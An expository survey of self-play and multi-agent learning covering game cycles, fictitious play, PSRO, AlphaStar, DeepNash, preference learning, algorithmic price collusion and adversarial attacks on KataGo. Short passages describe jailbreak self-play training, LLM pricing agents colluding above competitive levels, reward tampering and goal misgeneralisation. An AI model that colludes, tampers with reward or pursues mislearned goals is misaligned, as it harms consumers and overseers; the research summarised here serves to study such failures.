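In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof gives each strategy a number, which it signals by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. The 180 points there allow 180! orders, enough to encode about 1,000 bits. Both strategies then look up the intended winner in a shared table, and the other one resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle through all the strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of results among 47 strategies.

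These strategies are too weak for any sensible player to use. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels and rare among both the strongest strategies and those that try to lose. A diagram with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width would then look like a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly tree-search programs of varying strength. It sorted them into groups by repeatedly finding the equilibrium of the remaining agents and removing the agents that the equilibrium used. In real games such as Connect Four, the groups were largest at intermediate skill. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget between several battlefields, the groups kept growing with skill, because a stronger player has to mix over more allocations.

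The way a game's strategies are layered suggests how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below. If the training population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats the entire population must come from a higher layer, since no strategy can beat itself. With a smaller population, training may cycle within a layer.

Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with the sampled agents by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. In most of the real games, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents. But finding the critical size requires searching the entire game, which would solve the game anyway. Populations of every size cycled in the disc game, where agents are points in a circle and each beats those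 up to half a turn ahead of it.

### Why chess and Go are easier

Plain self-play has worked in Go despite the game's enormous cycles. In Go and chess, players take turns and can see the whole position, so repeated best responses eventually solve the game. Suppose a game lasts at most ten moves. The best last move doesn't depend on the opponent's policy, so the first round of best responses gets all the last moves right. The second round responds to correct last moves and so gets the second-last moves right, and after ten rounds every move is correct. The argument requires each version to respond well in every position, including ones its opponent never reaches. A neural network trained on its own games may not do this, so the argument is consistent with the successful attacks on Go programs.

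In rock-paper-scissors, neither player's best move can be determined first, because each depends on a move the player cannot see. Hidden cards have the same effect in poker, where the value of calling a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which is a property of its whole policy. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that repeated best responses converge in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. Their poker experiments suggest that they generally do not converge when information is hidden.

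Programs for chess and Go can also search ahead from the current position, so they play fairly well even with an early network. In the spinning-top picture, training then starts at a higher skill level, where cycles are rarer.

### Fictitious play with neural networks

Fictitious play avoids the cycle by responding to all past versions in equal proportion. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and switches moves whenever two are equally good will next play paper twice, then three rounds each of scissors, rock and paper in turn. After T rounds, the best opponent can win only 1/T per round against the average policy, or 0.01 after 100 rounds. The latest version remains fully exploitable, as in matching pennies.

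The average policy provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games with any number of players. Convergence still holds with approximate best responses if their errors shrink.

In games with several steps, the average must weight each past policy's choices in a situation by how often that policy reaches it. In the earlier example of two junctions, averaging separately at each one halved the agent's reward to 0.25. Only the policy that turns right at both junctions reaches the second after a right turn, so the weighted average always turns right there and earns 0.5.

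Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) uses two networks per agent:

1. A deep Q-network learns a best response from a store of recent games.
2. A second network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. It trains on a sample in which every past action has had an equal chance of being kept, so it approximates the average policy.
3. In each game, the agent plays the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.

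If agents only ever played the average policy, they would produce no best-response games for the second network to imitate.

Leduc poker has six cards, so it is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips per hand, and larger networks did better. Ordinary deep Q-learning remained highly exploitable, even when its past policies were averaged. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to its training games, which covered a narrow set of situations that changed abruptly. NFSP diverged when they replaced its sample of all past actions with a window of recent ones.

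In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The convergence theorem does not cover NFSP, which uses approximate best responses, an average policy learned by imitation and two networks that are always slightly out of date. The Leduc result is good evidence that these approximations can work, but the Hold'em result only compares NFSP with other programs, so it doesn't measure how far the policy is from equilibrium.

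### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, including those that are plainly bad. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights depend on how the versions perform against one another. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the population against the others and record the average results in a table.
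2. Treat the table as a one-shot game, in which choosing a policy is a single action, and compute a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

The third step keeps the opponents fixed, so each learner faces an ordinary decision process. The rule for choosing the mixture determines the method. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives plain self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle.

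In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium of the two-move game is to play paper, so the method adds scissors. The equilibrium is then to play each move a third of the time. No new policy can gain against it, so the method stops.

Double oracle is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in finite two-player games if its best responses are exact. Each round either adds a missing policy or shows that neither player can gain by deviating, and the number of policies is finite. But it may have to add every policy, as it does here, and a poker game has astronomically many. The guarantee also does not hold with trained networks, because training can fail to find a better response even when one exists.

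Lanctot and colleagues also built a faster approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. It is approximate because each level learns against slightly outdated copies of the levels below.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tested deep cognitive hierarchies, a method that trains each level of agents against a mixture of policies from lower levels. The test game was laser tag, where two agents score by hitting each other with beams of light. Pairs of independent learners averaged 30.4 points in total when they had trained together and 20.0 when they came from different training runs, a loss of 34 per cent. With a ten-level hierarchy, the loss was 5.5 per cent. On the largest map, the hierarchy reduced the loss from 72 to 15 per cent. Agents trained against a range of policies had less reason to rely on one partner's habits.

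In Leduc poker, both versions improved faster than NFSP early on, but NFSP ended up less exploitable. The PSRO policies won more from weak opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these policies gave up some precision in return for being able to adapt.

Training against an equilibrium mixture can also fail to produce stronger agents. Once a population in the disc game contains its own rock, paper and scissors, no policy can beat their equilibrium mixture, so training stops even if all three are weak. Balduzzi and colleagues instead trained each agent in the mixture only against the agents it already beat or tied, to build on its strengths. In a Blotto game with three areas and ten coins, this produced stronger populations than training against the equilibrium mixture or an equally weighted mixture of the population. Plain self-play did worst when only its final agent was evaluated,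 but when all its past versions were kept, it slightly outperformed the equilibrium and equal-weight methods.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which plays the full game of StarCraft II, applied these ideas on a much larger scale. The system began by imitating 971,000 human games, because random exploration would almost never discover a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps. It then trained in a league of 12 learning agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent:

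- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, are the ones that DeepMind intended to use. They play 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent are against old opponents that they can no longer beat and past exploiters.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents, looking for weaknesses. They can win with a strategy that any other opponent would easily defeat.
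- League exploiters train against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

When an exploiter succeeds or runs out of time, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league. It then resets main exploiters to the policy learned from human games, and does the same to league exploiters a quarter of the time, to encourage new strategies.

In matches against past players, the learner faces difficult opponents more often. If it beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p = 1 and win rates of 100, 90 and 50 per cent against three opponents, the learner plays the first in none of these games, the second in 17 per cent and the third in 83 per cent. With equal weights, a third of the games would be against an opponent that the learner always beats, and the learner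 could keep losing to a rare strategy because those losses would hardly affect its average result.

After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, compared with 84 per cent for agents that had only imitated people. In smaller experiments, agents trained by plain self-play earned high ratings but lost more of their ability to beat their past versions. The equilibrium among all the league's players put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests that the league was not cycling through the same strategies.

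Nobody has proved that the league converges. The theorem for fictitious play requires equal weights and good best responses, and the league has neither. The equilibrium among its players gives no guarantee against strategies that no league member uses. The human opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not measure whether people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

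### Regularised Nash dynamics in Stratego

Population methods need many networks, and an equilibrium may require mixing an enormous number of policies. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the learning process so that the latest policy converges. Its program, DeepNash, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each player has about 10^66 possible arrangements, so DeepNash cannot search over the ones the opponent might have chosen.

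The method, regularised Nash dynamics, has three steps:

1. Change the rewards. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and receives the opponent's penalty.
2. Let both players learn under the changed rewards until they settle.
3. Use the policies they settled on as the new references, and repeat.

If the player uses policy π and takes action a, and the opponent uses π′ and takes b, the player's changed reward is:

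r − η · log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + η · log(π′(b) / ρ′(b))

Here ρ and ρ′ are the reference policies and η sets the size of the penalty. The game remains zero-sum because each player's penalty is added to the other's reward.

With the original rewards, solutions of the replicator equation circle the equilibrium at a constant Kullback–Leibler distance. With the changed rewards, the distance to the resting point shrinks at a rate of at least η, so at η = 0.2 it halves at least every 3.5 time units.

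The resting point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from reference strategies in which both players show heads 99.9 per cent of the time. At the first resting point, the players show heads with probabilities 0.896 and 0.263. Solving the same equations with these probabilities as the new references gives 0.47 and 0.39. A third round gives 0.48 and 0.50, which an opponent could exploit for only about 0.05 per game. A larger η makes each round settle faster but keeps the players closer to their references, so they need more rounds.

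The sequence of resting points provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum one-shot games. Unlike the method in the proof, DeepNash uses a neural network to estimate values from sampled games, runs each round for a fixed number of training steps whether or not the policies have settled, and changes the references gradually. It also removes very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes, because the network gives every move at least a small probability.

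DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, placing third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier programs, none of which it had trained against. Perolat and colleagues describe it as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they say that calculating a best response in Stratego is infeasible. The results show that the policy is strong, but they don't measure how much a dedicated opponent could gain against it. In Rudolph and colleagues' smaller games, DeepNash's training method did no better than well-tuned PPO.

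### Self-play with language models

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences by fitting a reward model that scores each answer, then training the language model to get high scores. These scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three people rank summaries A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores for the three summaries are equal, so a model that always gives A looks optimal, although two of the three people prefer C.

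In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) treat this as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. At equilibrium in the example, the model gives each summary a third of the time, and no rival is preferred more than half the time. Their algorithm adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in DeepNash. When the policy is stored as a table, the algorithm's latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. For language models, they use approximations that the proof does not cover.

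Because storing and running an average of many large models takes a lot of memory and compute, later work also aims for guarantees about the latest policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) updates the reference policy during training to reach the equilibrium of the original game. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (2025) keeps the penalty and proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Both papers evaluate their language models mainly by comparing them with other models, which does not measure exploitability over all possible answers.

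*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by having it play tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game against its current self. In the poker game, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play, so the method compares each result with the average for that role. The model improves on tests of mathematics and reasoning, which are the main measure of success. It can improve in this way even if its strategies in the games still cycle.

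In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays a zero-sum game against itself, as both an attacker that writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and a defender that answers them. A separate model judges the result. Self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, and the defender resisted more jailbreaks than one trained against fixed attacks.

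The paper also proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every attack safely. A defender can always give a safe answer, so if some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. The proof assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, that the attacker could write any prompt and that the judge is right. Scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks do not test the first assumption, because a defender could pass them while losing to an attack that it resisted earlier in training.

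## What training selects when there is no fixed optimal policy

A developer who trains one agent on one task can describe the intended result in advance: it is the policy that earns the most reward. It is tempting to describe agents that train together in the same way, each as an approximation of the optimal policy for its own reward. The argument against this has four steps:

1. In a single-agent problem, the rewards and transition probabilities determine the optimal policies before training starts, so one can ask whether training reaches one of them.
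2. In a game, the best policy for one agent depends on what the other agents do.
3. Outside a few classes of games, an agent's reward therefore does not determine a best policy.
4. In all other games, "the optimal policy for this reward" does not describe what training produces.

Single-agent training in a finite Markov decision process has a fixed target, which is the highest achievable expected return. Several policies may achieve that return, and a neural network may never learn any of them, but its shortfall is still well defined.

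In some games, the rules alone determine an optimum. In a two-player zero-sum game, they determine the minimax value and the policies that secure it. "Optimal" then means best in the worst case, though another policy may earn more against a weak opponent. In a common-payoff game, the rules determine the best joint payoff, such as 11 in the climbing game, but each agent's best action can still depend on what its partner does. In the XOR game, two agents earn 1 by choosing different actions, so neither has a best action until the other has chosen. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each agent has a dominant action, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

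Other games have a single equilibrium that gradient learners reach from any starting point, so training has a fixed target even though no policy is best against every opponent. Suppose one player chooses x and loses (x − 1 − y/2)², and the other chooses y and loses (y − 1 − x/2)². The best x depends on y, but the only equilibrium is x = y = 2. Small gradient steps lead there because each player's own choice affects its gradient more than the other player's choice does. Garrido-Merchán gives the general condition, which J. B. Rosen published in 1965.

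The conclusion therefore holds for most general-sum games, with two qualifications. A trained agent may still be a best response to the agents it trained with, which a researcher can test by freezing those agents. Training also has a definite outcome, like any other program, once the developer has chosen the learning rule, starting policies and random seed, but predicting that outcome requires knowing the learning process as well as the rewards.

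### Equilibria, recurrent sets and noise

If learners settle, an equilibrium is the natural description of where they end up. But a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and in matching pennies the learners circle the only equilibrium without settling on it.

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose instead that the outcome of a game is the set of states that learning keeps returning to, even after small disturbances. In the left–right game, this set contains left–left and right–right but not the coin-tossing equilibrium, because the slightest disturbance there sends the learners to one of the other two. In matching pennies, the set contains every pair of policies, because learners that follow the replicator equation move in closed loops.

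Learning in larger games can be chaotic, which can make the set of recurrent states hard to describe. Papadimitriou and Piliouras approximate it with a graph. Each node is a joint action, and an arrow connects two nodes if one player gains by switching from the first to the second. A sink component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. In Shapley's game, where the row player wants to match and the column player wants to be one step ahead, the arrows run from A–A to A–B, B–B, B–C, C–C, C–A and back to A–A. The three cells where nobody wins have arrows out but none in, so the six winning cells form the only sink component. If play spends equal time in each, both players average 1/2. Fictitious play in this game earns about as much, while the Nash equilibrium gives each player only 1/3, so the graph describes fictitious play better than the equilibrium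 does.

Every game has at least one sink component, and a computer can find them all in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Piliouras state that a noisy version of multiplicative weights, which occasionally tries unused actions, reaches one with probability 1, and they conjecture that many other learning rules do too. If a game has several, the prediction is a probability of reaching each, which depends on where learning starts. The prediction can also be nearly uninformative, since the only sink component of matching pennies contains all four joint actions.

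α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies a similar idea to a set of trained policies. It imagines a population that uses one policy until a rare newcomer with another policy takes over, which is more likely if the newcomer scores better. The share of time that the population spends on each policy is that policy's score. Garrido-Merchán computes these scores for three policies. When they form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each gets one third. When the first beats the other two and the second beats the third, the first gets more than 99.99999 per cent. Applied to saved versions from a self-play run, α-Rank can therefore show whether the run has climbed or gone in circles.

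A cycle can be a good outcome. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents learn which strategy to use in a repeated game where each player can give up some payoff to increase the other's by more. The agents ended up cycling among three strategies: always cooperating, the reverse of tit-for-tat, and a form of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives. They cooperated almost all the time throughout the cycle, and their payoffs stayed close to those of full cooperation.

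Noise can determine which equilibrium the learners reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner: stag | Partner: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both stag–stag and hare–hare are equilibria, and stag–stag has the higher payoff. Garrido-Merchán analyses log-linear learning, in which one player at a time reconsiders and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · payoff), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. At β = 0.5, the hunters spend 26 per cent of the time at stag–stag and 43 per cent at hare–hare. At β = 2 the shares are 12 and 85 per cent, and at β = 10 they are 0.005 and 99.995 per cent.

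A mistake at stag–stag lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 1, and a mistake at hare–hare lowers it by 2. At β = 10, a player who reconsiders leaves stag–stag about once in 22,000 times and hare–hare about once in 485 million. The hunters therefore end up at hare–hare, which is harder to leave by mistake even though it is the worse equilibrium. But a training run may end long before such a rare mistake happens, and then the result depends on where the learners started.

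Geng and colleagues studied Q-learners that update on batches of recent play in a stag hunt. Smaller batches make the updates noisier and the jumps between equilibria more frequent. When exploration is rare, the learners spend more time cooperating if cooperation earns more against a partner who picks each action half the time. In the table above, hunting stag earns 2.5 against such a partner and hunting hare earns 3. To make noise favour stag–stag, a designer would have to raise its reward from 4 to above 5, even though it is already the best outcome for both players.

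Plain self-play selects for a policy that beats its most recent opponents but may lose to earlier ones. Training against a population widens the range of opponents, but what counts as a good policy still depends on which policies are in it.

### Q-learners that set prices

Pricing experiments test these descriptions in detail. When firms compete repeatedly and care enough about future profits, many prices above the competitive level can be part of an equilibrium, so the profit motive alone does not predict what they will charge.

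Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each made at a cost of 1, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.473 and each would earn about 0.22. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn about 0.34 per product. An independent Q-learner set each firm's price, choosing from 15 possible values with its own profit as the reward. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each learner had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. Exploration started out fully random and gradually fell toward zero. A session ended when neither learner's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

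In 1,000 sessions with a discount factor of 0.95, the learners gained on average 85 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, so each firm earned about 0.32 per period. The gain was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. With two firms, 64 per cent of sessions ended with constant prices, 24 per cent with prices that alternated between two levels, and 12 per cent with longer cycles. The gain fell to 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35 and was also small when the learners had no access to past prices.

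Calvano and colleagues argued that the learners had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, the other firm responded by cutting its own. Both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it. In about half the sessions, each learner's policy was a best response to the other's in the states that play reached.

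Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the reaction to a forced cut. They then froze the policies and forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. Its rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 89 per cent of pairs, the frozen policies led from all 225 states back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had also found that nearly all states led back to the long-run prices, and interpreted this as a return to cooperation after punishment.

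Forcing one firm to cut its price for one period lost it money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the firm then went back to a policy that had learned little about what to do after a cut. A firm that planned the whole sequence could profit. The best possible response to each frozen rival earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the learner's own policy. Calvano and colleagues had reported that their learners gave up only 0.2 per cent of their payoff. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier figure covering only single changes along the usual path. Training may also explain part of it, because most of their pairs trained for a fixed two million steps. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the gain was 10.4 per cent.

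They also paired learners from different training runs. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same swap but let the learners keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered as the new pairs adapted to each other. Each learner had therefore acquired a policy that worked with one particular partner, rather than a general strategy for keeping prices high. These policies were not minimax policies and, in most pairs, did not form a Nash equilibrium.

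High prices do not require threats. In a one-shot game where each player can pay 1 to give the other 4, refusing always earns more. Geng and colleagues nevertheless find that Q-learners with optimistic starting values can keep cooperating most of the time if they explore in fewer than half of rounds, because too little exploration leaves them with wrong estimates of what refusing would earn. Similarly, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which pricing Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. For the opposite case, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which prices lock in above the competitive level once experimentation ends.

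The results also depend on details of the simulated market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that replacing the 15 possible prices with 200 lowered the average index from 0.64 to 0.23. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) studied Q-learners in a market where firms take turns setting prices. The learners reached collusive equilibria when few prices were available, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended in price cycles still above the competitive level.

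Whether this could happen in real markets is disputed. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Q-learning works too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the experiments assume competitors who start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings. They suggest that such close coordination would itself need a cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues' sessions took about 850,000 periods to converge with typical settings, which is 97 years if prices change hourly, although prices began to rise much earlier. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, relaxes one of these assumptions by letting each firm choose its learner's exploration rate. At every equilibrium of that choice, both firms still earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium.

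Language models can reach high prices with much less delay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices in almost the same market, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. Each period, a model saw the last 100 periods of market history and its own notes. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. They rose further when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales. When the researchers replaced a model's notes at earlier points in the runs with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price exceeded the one in the original run by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. The high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2 and when the firms used different algorithms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent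 Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier studies paired identical or nearly identical agents, but real firms may use different ones.

These models did not train in the market, so their prices are not evidence of what multi-agent training selects. The prices do show that the objection about learning time does not apply to agents that can already reason about competitors when they enter the market.

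### What trained agents pursue

An agent's goal can stay fixed even when its best policy depends on what other agents do. A chess player, for example, can want to win every game and still play differently against different opponents. Arguments about the goals of trained agents rely on the idea of an optimal policy to different degrees, so the lack of a fixed one affects some of these arguments more than others.

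Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argues that a trained agent does not, by default, want reward. Under policy-gradient updates, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so the agent's goals depend on what it did in training. For example, an agent that never tries tampering with its reward signal gets no update that encourages tampering. The main counterargument is that tabular Q-learning provably finds the reward-maximising policy, whatever computations produce it. Turner replies that the proof requires the agent to try everything, which realistic agents do not.

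In most general-sum games, this counterargument fails even with unlimited exploration, because there is no single reward-maximising policy to converge to. That supports Turner's warning against predicting behaviour from the reward, but not the further claim that agents do not want reward. An agent that wanted only reward would also change its policy whenever its rivals changed theirs.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers whether training could produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. That objective might match the reward in training but differ from it elsewhere. The paper's case is theoretical, arguing for instance that varied environments favour a general search procedure over a long list of memorised responses. Later single-agent experiments showed that a capable policy can pursue the wrong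 goal. In one, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

A game still gives each agent a reward, so researchers can ask whether a learned objective matches it. The test is no longer simple, because the optimal policy depends on the other agents, which researchers must specify before they can compare an agent's behaviour with it. Changing opponents might provide the variety that favours general search, or they might provide very little, as when two learners settle into a convention that works only between them. Results from the pricing learners cannot show which happens, because a table of Q-values contains no search procedure and no objective that could differ from the reward.

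In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that a moving target can be an advantage, because agents that adapt to one another keep setting each other new problems, which can drive learning further than a fixed task would. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment from the same year is good evidence that this can happen. Its rewards depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

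If one fixed policy were best against every opponent, an agent that had found it would have no reason to change. This curriculum therefore depends on there being no such policy, but that does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, each best response also sets a new problem, but the sequence repeats after three steps. To distinguish progress from cycling, researchers have to test new agents against old ones or on tasks outside the game. New behaviour also may not be what the designers want, since a reward for winning favours any tactic that beats the current opponents.

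*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure in groups of agents: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists selection pressures and unstable dynamics among the factors that make these failures more likely. Its evidence ranges from laboratory experiments to examples from existing markets, but many of its concerns about more capable agents are still predictions. The stag hunt and the pricing market support its broader point that a group can produce a bad outcome even if no agent has a bad goal.

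When there is no fixed optimum, the same policy can behave well with one set of partners and badly with another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their trained pricing learners against nine simple scripted rivals, the average price index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 against the learners' training partners. A regulator who used only the scripted rivals would have seen nearly competitive prices.

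## What can be guaranteed about a system trained by self-play

A buyer who cannot test a game-playing system against every opponent may rely on the way it learned instead. The argument is that the program reached superhuman strength through self-play, so it plays near-optimally against anyone. It has four premises:

1. Training reached an equilibrium.
2. An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent.
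3. The network plays accurately even in positions that self-play rarely visits.
4. The system faces the same game in use as it did in training.

### Whether training reached an equilibrium

The convergence theorems for self-play mostly cover two-player zero-sum games and potential games, and assume a tabular setting, exact gradients or some other simplification. None covers a large neural network trained the way AlphaZero was. A particular run may still come close to an equilibrium, depending on the game. *GARIP* (2026) froze policies from several self-play methods and trained a new opponent against each. Pulling the policy towards a moving reference, as DeepNash does, helped in the games where plain self-play cycled. In a game without cycling, plain self-play produced the hardest policy to exploit.

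### Whether an equilibrium policy is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game the premise is a theorem with a one-line proof. Let x* and y* be an equilibrium, and let V(x, y) be the row player's average payoff. Since y* is the column player's best response to x*, no other policy y can leave the row player with less:

V(x*, y) ≥ V(x*, y*) = V*

If x is only approximately an equilibrium policy, the row player's expected payoff is below the best it can guarantee by at most the exploitability of x. The policy is "near-optimal" only in this sense, and another policy could earn much more against a particular opponent.

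The proof requires a single opponent with exactly opposed interests. Suppose instead that three players each choose left or right. If one player differs from the other two, it pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. The payoffs always add up to zero. All-left and all-right are both equilibria, because a player who switched alone would lose 2.

Suppose player A comes from a training run that settled on all-left, and players B and C come from one that settled on all-right. All three are using equilibrium policies, but A loses 2 in every round, the worst result in the game. If B alone had switched from left to right, B would have taken the loss, but A takes it when B and C both switch.

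A can protect itself a little by tossing a coin. At worst, B and C then make the same choice as each other, so A is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. So no policy guarantees A the payoff of 0 that it earns in equilibrium.

A system trained by self-play can do poorly even when the other players aren't hostile. In the XOR game, agents from different training runs can earn nothing when paired, although they share a reward.

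### Positions that self-play rarely visits

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy must play well enough in every position that an opponent can force, even if two copies of the policy would rarely reach it. It may still make some mistakes, but an opponent that gives up 0.3 to reach an unusual position can win back at most 0.3 there.

Self-play gives little practice in such positions. Suppose the opponent can set a trap that loses to the correct reply and wins against any other, while every other line of play is even. A copy of the learner that expects the correct reply will avoid the trap, so the trap comes up only through exploration, in perhaps one game in 10,000. If later training on other positions makes the network forget the correct reply, its average result in self-play falls by only 0.0002 per game, but an opponent who always sets the trap will beat it every time.

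Self-play can repair this only if a copy happens to find a successful trap and so learns to repeat it. If the trap takes ten unusual moves and exploration picks each with probability one tenth, the whole sequence appears on average once in ten billion games. A table that covers every position avoids the problem if each position is visited often enough, so the premise is reasonable for small games and doubtful for large ones.

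### Whether the game stays the same

Even an exact equilibrium policy is an equilibrium of only one particular game, so the guarantee no longer holds if the rules, legal moves or information change. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play, mainly in small poker games, and then let an adversary forbid some of their legal moves. The adversary's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training.

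Whether this premise holds depends on where people use the system. A board game has fixed rules, but a market does not.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a favourable case for the argument because its two players have opposed interests and can both see the whole board, and researchers can test a program under the rules it trained on. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

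The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but could not read its weights. Because a beginner would lose every game and learn little, the adversary first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

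The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

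A new adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The table gives its results against the unpatched program. A visit is roughly one step of look-ahead in the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
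| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
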